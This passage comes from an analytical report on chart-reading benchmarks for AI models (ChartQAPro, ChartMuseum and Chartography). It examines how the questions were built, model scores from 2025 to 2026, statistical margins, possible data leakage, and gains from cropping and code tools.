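| Short answer | 80.0% | 53.6% | 51.5% | 37.4% |
| Conversational | 88.7% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| Fact-checking | 92.0% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| Multiple choice | 94.0% | 78.0% | 69.2% | 61.7% |
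| Hypothetical | 70.4% | 46.1% | 39.9% | 30.8% |

Models did best on multiple-choice and fact-checking questions, where they can guess. On the fact-checking questions, two weak models got the same 41.0% (100 out of 244) with the answer-only prompt, probably because each gave the same verdict every time. If so, GPT-4o's 45.5% with that prompt is barely better than a model could score without looking at the chart.

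The gap between the student and the models is largest on the conversational questions, at about 45 points for Claude and Gemini. The student answered only 50 of these questions, but the gap is still much too large to be chance. The paper doesn't explain it. Following references back through a conversation should not be hard for these models, so the difficulty may lie in the calculations, which the team asked the drafting models to make complex. However, the student found the conversational questions easier than the short-answer ones.

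The ChartQAPro paper also examines 150 random samples and describes three main kinds of error: misreading values from the image, failing to follow the instructions, and miscalculating. The proprietary models' main problem was misreading, especially on crowded charts and charts without printed values. This agrees with the earlier experiments on unlabelled charts. The paper doesn't report how many errors were of each type, so we can't tell from the sample how much better the models would do if they read every value correctly.

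### Hard questions or unclear ones

Some of the difficulty could also come from faulty questions. A second team member reviewed each question and agreed with the first on the answer only 66.2% of the time. The two then discussed every disagreement and corrected the question or the answer until they agreed.

An initial disagreement rate of one in three doesn't mean that a third of the final answers are wrong. Some reviewers probably made mistakes on hard questions. Others may have caught errors in the drafts, since the preprint includes an example in which a model wrote a reasonable question but gave the wrong answer. The team accepted only differences of less than 1% for estimated values, so two careful people could easily disagree about the height of an unlabelled bar. ChartQA's crowd workers had a similar rate of exact agreement.

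The student's results give a better idea of what problems remained after the corrections. The student missed a fifth of the short-answer questions, despite being an expert and having the same prompts as the models. Some of those misses must be the student's own mistakes, but others may come from questions that are still unclear or from scoring that rejected right answers. Nobody seems to have audited the final answer key, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

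The ChartQAPro paper checked for leaked answers by giving four proprietary models the fact-checking questions with a blank image. All four scored between 16% and 32%, below the 37% from random guessing, mostly because they responded "unanswerable". This shows that the models detected the missing chart, but it is weaker evidence that they hadn't memorised anything, because a model could recognise a claim and still respond "unanswerable" without a chart.

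### Scores in 2026

The best comparison of newer models comes from ByteDance, which released its Seed2.0 models in February 2026. The web page ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* gives these scores, with no ChartQAPro score for Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model in the comparison:

| Model | ChartQAPro | CharXiv, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 71.2% | 80.5% |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 70.3% | 79.9% |
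| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.6% | 82.1% |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 65.2% | 70.8% |
| Seed1.8 | 63.0% | 71.4% |

Two models scoring near 70% need to be about 2.9 points apart to be ranked. Among the top four, only Seed2.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 are further apart than that, at 3.6 points. That gap is doubtful too, because ByteDance compared its own model with a competitor's, and scores on ChartQAPro depend heavily on the prompt. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes special scoring arrangements for several other tests but none for ChartQAPro, so ByteDance probably used the standard rules. GPT-5.2 is last of the four on ChartQAPro but nominally first on CharXiv's reasoning questions, where the four are too close to rank.

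ChartQAPro still separates the leading models from clearly weaker ones. Seed2.0 Pro scores 6.0 points higher than the small Seed2.0 Mini, a reliable gap, though smaller than the 9.7 points between them on CharXiv. But by February 2026, ChartQAPro could no longer reliably rank most of the leaders, which fits ChartMuseum's finding that it separates frontier models poorly.

In July, Garre and colleagues gave a top score of 72%, without naming the model. That is less than a point above the February figure, while the best CharXiv reasoning score rose from about 82% to above 90% over roughly the same period. ChartQAPro scores may have stopped rising, or developers may have stopped reporting them. After an update in late April, ByteDance Seed dropped ChartQAPro from its results page but kept CharXiv. Higher scores for the frontier models of late 2026 don't seem to be public.

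These results look closer to stagnation than to saturation on ChartQAPro. Most of the leading models score too close together to rank, but they are still about 12 points below the student's weighted score. A better model could still score clearly higher if the current ones share a weakness in reading unlabelled values. But if the missing points come mostly from unclear questions or from scoring that rejects right answers, there is less room above 72% than the student's score suggests. An audit of the questions that all the leading models miss, like the one *DatBench* did for ChartQA, would help to show which explanation is right.

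## ChartMuseum: questions that depend on visual reasoning

The proprietary models' main problem on ChartQAPro was misreading values from the drawing. ChartMuseum, a 2025 benchmark by Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, concentrates on that weakness. About half of its questions are easiest to answer by comparing lengths, positions or colours. A transcript of the chart's printed text, which was enough to answer most ChartQA questions, helps little with these.

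### How the team wrote the questions

Thirteen computer science researchers wrote 1,162 questions on 928 charts from 184 websites. The charts range from figures in scientific papers to infographics on Reddit. The researchers wrote the questions without language models, and dropped templates after an early trial because the questions were too alike. Each question took about 20 minutes. A researcher spent ten minutes finding a chart and writing the question and answer, the paper's first author spent five answering it independently, and the two spent another five fixing any problems.

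Every question has at least four possible answers, so guessing adds little to a model's score. Each also has a single correct answer, without ChartQA's 5% tolerance. On charts without printed values, the questions are therefore limited to comparisons and to values that line up with a labelled tick on the axis. This avoids most of the problems with ChartQA's scoring rule.

GPT-4.1 mini marks the responses against the answer key. Its instructions allow tiny differences, such as 32.34 for 32.35, but require years to match exactly. Jiang and colleagues later had two other models re-mark more than 25,000 responses to ChartMuseum questions and their variants. Any two of the three judges agreed about 98% of the time, and the overall scores barely changed.

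The questions are less varied than the charts. In a random sample of 50, 26 asked about extremes, such as the highest or lowest value, which is almost the same share as in CharXiv. Tang and colleagues argue that their questions take more steps to answer than CharXiv's, and that the steps differ from chart to chart.

### Four kinds of question

The team set aside 162 questions for development and uses the other 1,000 as the test set. The question writers sorted them into four kinds:

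- Textual (123 test questions). The model can answer almost entirely by reasoning in words and numbers. One chart plots foods by cost per 100 calories and calories per gram, and the question is which meat gives Bob the most weight for $5. Multiplying the two figures gives a number proportional to the cost per gram, which is lowest for chicken wings.
- Visual (510). The answer is easiest to see in the drawing. One chart has a row for each season of *The Simpsons* and a square for each episode. The question gives the length of season 9, 25 episodes, and asks for the median over the first nine seasons. Four rows tie for the longest, so those seasons all have 25 episodes. The median is the fifth-highest number, and the next-longest row is one square shorter, so the answer is 24.
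- Visual or textual (234). Either approach works. To find the city where rent takes the largest share of income, a reader can divide the printed numbers or look for the income bar that the rent bar covers almost completely.
- Synthesis (133). The question needs both kinds of reasoning, for example following flows through a diagram and then subtracting the percentages printed on them.

Scores by question type are only a rough guide to the two skills, because the boundaries between the types are not sharp. In the question about Bob, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had to estimate the position of each dot from the axes, which the team defines as visual reasoning. In the *Simpsons* question, GPT-4.1 listed the length of every season instead of comparing rows. It may have counted the squares, or it may have remembered the episode counts from training data, since the show is famous.

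### Plots without any text

Tang and colleagues also ran an experiment on computer-generated plots that contained no text. Each image had three to nine figures, either overlaid or side by side. The 13 questions covered five types of plot and asked, for instance, which histograms had a long left tail or which line was the most volatile.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on histograms fell steadily as the number of figures grew, in both layouts. On the other plots, its accuracy fell or levelled off, mostly below human accuracy. Two researchers who had not helped make the plots answered 1,560 questions between them, and their accuracy generally stayed perfect regardless of the number of figures.

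Part of Claude's decline may come from guessing. Suppose a model identifies the right figure half the time, however many figures there are, and otherwise picks one at random. It would score 67% with three figures and 56% with nine. Guessing can't explain why the model did worse than people, though, since people hardly needed to guess. The experiment tested only one model, from February 2025.

### Scores at release

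The team tested 21 models on the 1,000 test questions, asking each to reason before answering. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Visual | Synthesis | Visual or textual | Textual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.2% | – | – | – | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 64.7% | 70.1% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 52.5% | 56.4% | 71.8% | 86.2% | 61.7% |
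| o4-mini | 51.2% | 66.2% | 68.4% | 86.2% | 61.5% |
| o3 | 50.4% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6% | 55.6% | 69.2% | 88.6% | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 53.4% | 61.5% | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 53.4% | 54.3% | 78.9% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 45.1% | 50.9% | 65.9% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.4% | 35.3% | 42.3% | 68.3% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.4% | 24.8% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 26.8% |

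Every model did much worse on visual questions than on textual ones. Tang and colleagues describe the drop as 35% to 55%. In percentage points, the drop was 32 to 42 for the proprietary models and as little as 12 for the weakest open models, which did badly on everything.

People, unlike the models, did better on visual questions than on the rest. They got 56 of 57 visual questions right, which leaves 37 of 43 on the other kinds, or 86%. The best models did at least as well as that on textual questions. The samples are small, but nearly all of the models' shortfall in 2025 seems to have been in reading the visual parts of charts.

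The human score of 93% slightly overstates individual performance because it comes from majority votes among three people. The six participants individually scored between 76% and 96%, with an average of about 91%. They were also among the 13 question writers, so they knew what kind of answer to look for, although they answered only their colleagues' questions.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.4 points higher with extended thinking, a difference that could easily be chance, and its score on textual questions fell slightly. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models were limited by their visual perception, because longer reasoning doesn't correct a misread chart.

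### Separating models at release

ChartMuseum separated the mid-ranked models well. The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were spaced about six points apart, more than the 4.4-point gap needed to distinguish two overall scores on 1,000 questions. The best proprietary model scored 24.5 points higher than the best open models.

ChartMuseum didn't reliably rank the leading models. The top four scored between 60.9% and 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was only just behind. Those gaps are smaller than the 3 to 4 points that Tang and colleagues found necessary to tell models apart. On the 162 development questions, o3 came first with 67.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 65.4%, which also suggests that the order at the top was mostly chance.

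So at release, the best models on ChartMuseum were tied about 30 points below the human score, which is stagnation rather than saturation.

### Where the models went wrong

To find out which visual skills the models lacked, Tang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving out textual questions. They also checked which skills a random sample of 50 questions required. A question can require several skills, and an answer can contain several errors.

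| Skill or error | Questions that need the skill | Claude's wrong answers | Gemini's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out marks by colour, shape or pattern | 20% | 34% | 28% |
| Comparing sizes, heights or shades | 50% | 28% | 26% |
| Following a line or arrow | 26% | 14% | 12% |
| Finding a position on an axis | 22% | 6% | 28% |
| Wrong strategy | – | 16% | 2% |
| Faulty textual reasoning | – | 6% | 2% |

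Errors rarely came from textual reasoning. Half of the questions involve a comparison, but only about a quarter of the wrong answers contain a failed comparison, so comparing seems to have been easier for the models than finding the right marks. Samples of 50 are too small to support finer distinctions. For example, the team considers errors in finding axis positions overrepresented for Gemini, but this is based on 14 wrong answers where about 11 would be expected.

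In a strategy error, the model misses an easy visual way to find the answer and often tries to extract numbers instead. In one case, a line chart shows the number of posts about "decision fatigue" each year, with only a few values printed, including 12 for 2016. The question asks how many years had 12 posts or fewer. A person can compare each point's height with the one for 2016 and count five. Claude tried to estimate the values, couldn't decide about 2017, and answered six.

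Gemini made a similar mistake on a chart of paper plane flights coloured by day of the week. When asked which day had the widest range of distances, it tried to work out a minimum and maximum for every day and concluded that the chart didn't contain enough information. But the shortest and longest flights are both in Friday's colour, so the answer is Friday and no measuring is needed.

### The comparison with three older tests

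In an appendix, Tang and colleagues compare how far apart models score on ChartQA, CharXiv, ChartQAPro and ChartMuseum, using the same prompt for all four. They report large differences between models on ChartMuseum but not on the other three, and say that ChartQAPro "does not effectively distinguish performance of frontier models".

The ChartMuseum team was presenting a rival test, so its claim deserves some scrutiny. The comparison is also incomplete because, to save money, the team ran o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only on ChartMuseum, where o3 alone cost about $100. The team also left out ChartQAPro's conversational and unanswerable questions. That omission probably didn't make ChartQAPro look worse, since in the ChartQAPro team's own results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash grows without the unanswerable questions.

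Those same results show that ChartMuseum doesn't always separate models better than ChartQAPro. On ChartQAPro with step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 on ChartMuseum. ChartQAPro was therefore at least as good at separating these two models, which were among the best known of 2024. ChartMuseum was much better at separating Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a gap of 23.3 points compared with 9.8 on ChartQAPro.

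The claim that CharXiv doesn't separate models either is harder to defend. Elsewhere in the paper, Tang and colleagues say that scores on CharXiv's reasoning questions vary widely. Jiang and colleagues, who had no chart benchmark of this kind to promote, ran nine proprietary models on about 150 questions from each of three tests. The gap between the best and worst model was 9 points on ChartQA, 36 on CharXiv and 39 on ChartMuseum. Both newer tests separated the models far better than ChartQA did, and about equally well.

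By February 2026, ChartQAPro no longer separated most of the leading models, so the criticism of it had become largely correct. But the same criticism had applied to ChartMuseum from the start, because its top five models were tied.

### From 63% to 86%

The top models stayed nearly tied through 2025. On the ChartMuseum (2025) team's own leaderboard, GPT-5 mini scores 63.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.0% and GPT-5 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.1 is slightly lower at 59.1%. The leaderboard appears to list no models from 2026.

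Scores then rose quickly. Garre and colleagues give a top score of 86% for July 2026, and Surge AI says in its launch post for the same project that several models exceed 80%. Neither names the top-scoring model. As with the top CharXiv score, the paper's "no tools" label is doubtful, so it's unclear whether the model could zoom in on the chart.

Near 86%, two models' headline scores must differ by about 3 points to rank them. If the leading models all score between 80% and 86%, the test can still separate the top of that range from the bottom, but not much more. The best score is seven points below the human score, which is uncertain by about five points either way. Surge AI, which blames faulty answer keys for many of the remaining errors, gives no error rate for ChartMuseum. ChartMuseum therefore looks close to saturation a little over a year after its release, though nobody can confirm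 that without the other models' scores.

The benchmark is public, so leaked answers could have contributed to the rise. When Jiang and colleagues changed the data in 142 of the development questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 52.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 69.0% to 54.1%, similar to the drop they found for GPT-5.4. When these models repeated an old answer that was now wrong, they also tended to repeat claims about the original chart. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an outdated answer about how long people watch TV and justified it with a description that fitted the old chart better than the new one.

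But leakage can't fully explain these drops. GPT-4.1 came out before ChartMuseum and can't have trained on its answers, yet its score fell from 50.7% to 39.2%, proportionally about as much as GPT-5.4's. Some of the new charts were harder. In one, the peak of a line moved to a month with no label on the axis, so the model had to work out the month instead of reading it. Nobody seems to have run this test on the models that score above 80%.

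### What made the visual questions easier

The 2026 scores aren't broken down by question type, but some of the rise must have come from visual questions. Even if the top model got all 490 other questions right, it would need 370 of the 510 visual ones to reach 86% overall. That is 73% of the visual questions, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zooming tools are an obvious candidate. OpenAI's o3 popularised a technique in which the model crops and enlarges parts of an image while it reasons. The evidence that this helps with charts is weak so far:

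- Wizwand's *Chart Understanding and Reasoning on ChartMuseum* lists DeepEyes-7B, a small model trained to crop and zoom, at 28.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary model of the same size, has 26.8%, which is within the margin of error.
- *ChartAgent* (2025) reports only minor gains when GPT-4o could crop and zoom. Its authors argue that charts need specialised tools for measuring values.
- In *Hierarchical Visual Agent* (2026), a model with a zoom tool scored 58.9% on CharXiv's reasoning questions. Giving it a code tool as well lowered the score to 50.1%, and a system that managed both tools more carefully reached 64.2%. So extra tools can hurt if the model uses them badly.

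Image resolution doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. When Jiang and colleagues halved the width and height of their redrawn ChartMuseum charts, removing three-quarters of the pixels, the average score of five GPT models fell only from 53.5% to 51.1%. GPT-5.4 lost the most, 5.6 points. This may mean that stronger models make more use of fine detail, but the drop amounts to only eight of 142 answers.

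The evidence for training is stronger. Wizwand also lists a model trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, at 32.9%, about six points above Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was probably its starting point. *CharTool* (2026) describes small Qwen models that gained 8 to 10 points on CharXiv's reasoning questions after learning to use tools, and attributes much of their advantage to the training data. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that other recent studies agree that such training helps mostly by making the model itself more capable, not through the enlarged images that the tools return.

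Training a model to reason at length can also help, though the effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was small. On the ChartMuseum leaderboard, the ordinary version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 31.4% on visual questions, and the reasoning version scores 38.8%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gains almost nothing. Among frontier models, GPT-5.4 gained 15.5 points on Surge AI's chart benchmark from a higher reasoning setting.

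Better image encoders, which turn pixels into something the language model can use, are the hardest explanation to test because a new model usually combines a new encoder, new training data and a new language model. Overall scores can also be misleading. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B, the overall score rose from 26.8% to 40.0%, passing that of the older 72-billion-parameter model. But the score on textual questions rose by 28.5 points and on visual questions by only 8.4, and the older, larger model was still nominally ahead on visual questions.

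## Chartography: charts used in professional work

In July 2026, when several models already scored above 80% on ChartMuseum, the data company Surge AI launched a much harder test called Chartography. Its 100 questions are about charts from professional work, such as the survival curves doctors use to compare treatments and the contour maps engineers use to look up wind speeds. The reader usually has to estimate values that aren't printed on the chart, and often has to know conventions that the chart doesn't explain. At launch, the best model scored 45.0%.

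### Surge's reasons for another test

In their August paper on the test, Garre and colleagues say that older chart benchmarks consist mostly of bar, line, pie and scatter charts, with questions that take one or two steps. They also attribute many of frontier models' remaining errors on these benchmarks to faulty answer keys. If so, a model that scores 90% on an older test may have almost no room to improve.

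The paper offers no evidence for the claim about answer keys beyond a reference to its own review of earlier benchmarks, which contains no audit, error count or example. Surge AI is more cautious in its launch post, saying only that many of the misses "appear to come from" such errors. The *DatBench* audit gives the claim some support for ChartQA. The evidence for CharXiv is little more than a couple of doubtful grades, and there seems to be none for ChartMuseum.

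### The tasks

Clinicians, engineers, scientists and financial professionals each picked or drew a chart from their own field and wrote a question like the ones they answer at work. They also wrote out every value they read off the chart and every calculation. Three other experts checked the intended reading, the wording and the range of accepted answers. The team revised or rejected any task that didn't have a single defensible answer.

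Besides survival curves and contour maps, the charts include candlestick charts of share prices, wind roses (circular charts of how often the wind blows from each direction), Sankey diagrams (which show flows as bands of different widths) and three-dimensional surfaces. Chartography uses 81 charts found online and 19 made by its authors. Engineering accounts for 34 tasks, while healthcare and finance have ten each, too few to show which model is best in either field.

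The rules exclude questions that a model could answer without the chart, but one published example may not meet this requirement. It asks for the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl, using a growth chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC also publishes these percentiles as tables, so a model might have memorized the answer.

### The riprap task

One task uses a US government design chart for riprap aprons, which are beds of loose rock that engineers lay where a drainpipe discharges so that the water doesn't wash the soil away. The chart has curves for different pipe diameters, and engineers use them to read how long the apron must be for a given flow. The task is to find the minimum width of the apron's downstream end when a 48-inch pipe carries 73 cubic feet of water per second.

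The reader first has to find the 48-inch curve, which doesn't extend down to 73 cubic feet per second. The chart has no instructions for that case, but engineers use the curve's lowest plotted value, here a length of 26 feet. The width is the length plus the pipe's 4-foot diameter, or 30 feet. Answers from 29 to 31 feet count as correct.

Garre and colleagues report that every model missed the convention. Many extended the curve past its end instead. One got a length of about 32 feet this way, made up a formula that adds three pipe diameters instead of one, and answered 44 feet. (Extending the curve below its lowest value should have given less than 26 feet, so this model probably misread the chart as well.)

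Someone who reads charts perfectly but has never designed an apron would probably fail this task too. This is deliberate, because the team counts a practitioner's background knowledge as part of reading a professional chart. As a result, a model can score low either because it misperceives the chart or because it lacks that knowledge.

### A range for each chart

How precisely a person can read a value depends on the gridline spacing, curve thickness and image resolution. The team therefore had each task's author set the accepted range, instead of allowing a 5% margin on every task. Of the 100 answers, 51 have accepted ranges, 25 are exact numbers, and 24 are items, sets or rankings.

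The benefit is clearest on the growth chart. The right answer is about 101 cm, and a 5% tolerance would accept anything from 96 to 106 cm. That range includes the heights for the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a model could follow the wrong curve and still get credit. Surge accepts only 100 to 101 cm. But on the riprap task, a 5% tolerance would accept 28.5 to 31.5 feet, which is hardly different from the expert's range.

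Ranges set by hand can also be wrong. Surge AI's launch post gives the growth-chart answer as 100.5 cm and the paper gives it as 101.0 cm, but both accept 100 to 101 cm. If the paper's answer is correct, a response of 100.0 passes despite being 1 cm too low, while 101.5 fails despite being only 0.5 cm too high. The paper uses 101.5 as its example of a misread curve, but elsewhere it gives the precision of such a chart as 0.5 cm, which would make 101.5 correct.

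Answers with several parts earn credit only if every part is right. For example, one question asks for the three directions with the most strong wind on a wind rose. The answer is south, south-southwest and west, and a model that gave two of these plus southwest scored zero. The team argues that a professional can't use a reading with an important part missing or wrong. The rule also lowers scores, since a model that reads each of three values correctly 80% of the time gets all three right only about half the time.

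### Scores at launch

Garre and colleagues tested 18 models from eight developers, 12 of them at two levels of reasoning effort, making 30 configurations. Each model received the question and the chart in one message and had no tools for cropping, zooming or running code. It answered every task 20 times. The table shows some of the results. Models that had only one setting are in the first column of scores.

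| Model | Default or only setting | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.1% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.6% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.6% | – |
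| Mistral Large 3 | 9.0% | – |

More reasoning helped in 11 of the 12 pairs, with a median gain of 4.5 points. The team attributes the modest gains to the fact that thinking longer about a misread value doesn't correct it. In the transcripts they read, models often worked out further consequences of a wrong reading instead of looking at the chart again. Tang and colleagues concluded something similar from ChartMuseum. This explanation doesn't account for GPT-5.4, whose score more than doubled. Either that model does look again when it has more time, or many of its failures at the default setting didn't come from misreading the chart.

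### How the models failed

The paper describes several kinds of failure, but doesn't count them:

- Missing faint or thin features. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and overlooked three thinner ones beside it, so every model failed the task.
- Choosing the right curve but misreading its position, for example by placing a peak two gridlines too low or treating a nonlinear scale as linear.
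- Misjudging three-dimensional surfaces, which had some of the lowest scores. No model used the projected gridlines that trained people rely on.
- Breaking a convention, as in the riprap task.

Often the model picked the right curve, formula and procedure but misread one value and got the wrong answer. Such mistakes are easy to overlook because nearly everything else in the solution is right.

### What the margins of error cover

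The paper gives each score with a 95% margin of error of 0.9 to 1.4 points. It doesn't explain how the team calculated these margins, but they are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Take GPT-5.6 Sol's 45.0%, which has a stated margin of 1.1 points and rests on 2,000 answers. If those answers had come from 2,000 different tasks, the margin would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55/2000} = 0.022$$

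or 2.2 points. Twenty answers to each of 100 tasks can't tell us more about chart reading in general than one answer to each of 2,000 tasks. A margin that covered the choice of tasks would therefore have to be at least 2.2 points. The other 29 margins are too small in the same way. They evidently show how much a score would change if the team ran the same 100 tasks again.

The stated margin also makes it possible to work out the larger one. A margin of 1.1 points corresponds to a standard error of 0.56 points, which implies that run-to-run variation contributes about 0.063 to the variance of a single answer. The total variance is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.248. The remaining 0.185 comes from differences between tasks, because the model nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. For a fresh set of 100 tasks with 20 answers each, the standard error is

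$$\sqrt{\frac{0.185}{100} + \frac{0.063}{2000}} = 0.043$$

or 4.3 points, for a margin of about 8.5 points either way. With one answer per task, the standard error would be 5.0 points. The other 19 runs thus improved it by less than a point, and only more tasks would improve it much further. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a guide from the job site's engineers, recommends intervals that cover both the choice of inputs and the variation between runs. Its method is to run each input several times and then resample the inputs.

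Garre and colleagues warn readers not to rank one model above another when their intervals overlap. By the stated margins, GPT-5.6 Sol at its default setting (39.5%) is clearly ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash (35.9%), but another hundred tasks could easily reverse their order. Judging by headline scores alone, two models near 40% need to be almost 12 points apart to be ranked reliably, so even GPT-5.6 Sol's lead at maximum effort isn't secure.

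A question-by-question comparison would separate the models better. If Wang's rule of thumb from text benchmarks holds here, a gap of six or seven points would be enough to tell two models apart, and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort would be reliably ahead of every other model. The order from second to fifth place would still be uncertain. Models scoring below 15% are clearly weaker than the leaders by any of these standards, so the test separates strong models from weak ones.

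### Tasks chosen because a model failed

While assembling the test, Garre and colleagues ran candidate tasks on frontier models and kept only those that at least one model failed in a meaningful way. They say they did this to guarantee that the tasks were difficult.

Because of this filtering, the score can't be used to estimate how often models fail at professional chart reading. Surge doesn't say how many candidate questions it discarded. If it discarded as many as it kept, and models solve nearly all of the discarded ones, a score of 45% would correspond to more than 70% on the original pool.

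Screening can also distort the ranking. Suppose three equally good models each solve 60% of the candidate tasks, and their mistakes are independent. If two of them do the screening and a task is dropped when both solve it, 36% of the tasks are dropped. On the remaining tasks, the two screeners score 37.5%, while the third model still scores 60%. Real models share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, and more screeners reduce it further. But the paper doesn't name the models used for screening, so nobody outside Surge can tell which leaderboard entries the screening put at a disadvantage.

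A third problem is that screening tends to keep faulty tasks. If the answer key is wrong, a model that reads the chart correctly is marked wrong, and the task stays in the benchmark. The three expert reviews should catch many such faults. However, the paper says that reviewers checked the task author's reading, not that they answered the questions themselves, and it gives no human score.

### The judge and the seller

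Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came second among the 18 models, also grades all the models' answers, including its own. Garre and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the grading leaves little room for error. The judge sees the answer key and the accepted range but never the chart, so it usually only has to check whether a number falls within the limits. This is reasonable, but unlike CharXiv's team, they don't report how often the judge agrees with people.

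Anthropic's own results give a rough check. The company marks Chartography with its own system, using the same tasks and ranges.

| Model, highest effort, no tools | Surge's score | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 29.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% | 42.6% |

Google's model doesn't seem to mark Claude down much, since Surge's figures are slightly lower than Anthropic's for three models and higher for the fourth, Claude Fable 5.1. But the difference for Claude Fable 5.1 is 3.6 points, about three times the typical stated margin, and using Surge's figure instead of Anthropic's moves it from behind GPT-5.6 Sol (45.0%) to just ahead.

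Like Mercor, Surge AI sells expert-written data to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in the results. The menu on its web page for *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, lists off-the-shelf products, training and experts next to the benchmarks. This interest doesn't make the scores wrong, and others can check them using the public tasks and code. But it is a reason to be careful with Surge AI's claim that the gap between 90% on older tests and under 50% on this one is the boundary between impressive demos and dependable professional systems.

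### The same tasks with tools

That description became harder to defend eight days after the date of Surge's launch results. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic published scores for models that could crop the image and analyse it with code. The scores appeared in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. A later Anthropic card added scores for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

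| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |

The gains of 44 to 58 points are far larger than any that zooming tools had achieved on ChartMuseum or CharXiv, though those experiments mostly used small or older models. Enlarging the image probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because half of Chartography's images are no more than 990 pixels wide, small enough for a model to take in without much loss. With code, a model can also find the pixel positions of a curve and two axis ticks and calculate the value instead of judging it by eye.

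The result also suggests that missing knowledge didn't cause most of the failures. If it had, tools would have helped much less, because cropping and measuring don't teach a model how engineers size an apron. Garre and colleagues suspected this, writing that better visual reading alone would raise scores substantially.

Tools also bring the models closer together. The five Claude models are spread over almost 26 points without tools, but the top four are within 3.2 points with them, which is too close to rank on 100 tasks. Chartography was therefore already losing its ability to separate tool-using models in the month it appeared. A professional who uses an AI agent to read charts would normally let it crop images and run code, so these scores are closer to practical use than the 45%. Surge prefers the version without tools because it isolates what a model can see, and asks developers who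 use tools to report both scores.

The scores with tools also give a better idea of the highest achievable score. Unless Claude Fable 5.1 often matched wrong answers in the key, a careful reader can reach the key's answer on at least about 86% of the tasks. The screening may have let some faulty tasks through, but probably no more than about one in seven.

### Scores since the launch

The best score without tools has also risen quickly. In early December 2026, the top of the live leaderboard that Garre and colleagues maintain looked like this:

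| Model | Score without tools |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% |

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, aren't on the leaderboard. It doesn't date its scores, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October 2026. The best score therefore seems to have risen by almost 27 points in roughly three months, whereas a rise of 23 points on ChartMuseum took more than a year.

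Better vision is the most obvious explanation for the progress, but not the only possible one. The tasks and their answers have been public since July, so later models may have trained on them or on similar material. The progress may also look larger than it is because Surge picked tasks that the models of the time failed and didn't test them on newer models. Anthropic's early results with tools, however, came too soon after the launch for a model to have trained on the published answers.

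The first two models are tied, and Claude Opus 5.5 is close enough that it could come first on a new set of tasks. GPT-6 Sol is 18 points below the top and would very likely still be behind on new tasks. Some newer models further down score below their predecessors, such as Muse Spark 1.3, which scores 27.6% compared with 32.1% for Muse Spark 1.2. If the margins of error are still about one point, Muse Spark 1.3 is worse on these 100 tasks, but the difference is too small to show that it is worse at reading professional charts in general.

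## Other ways to make visual tests harder

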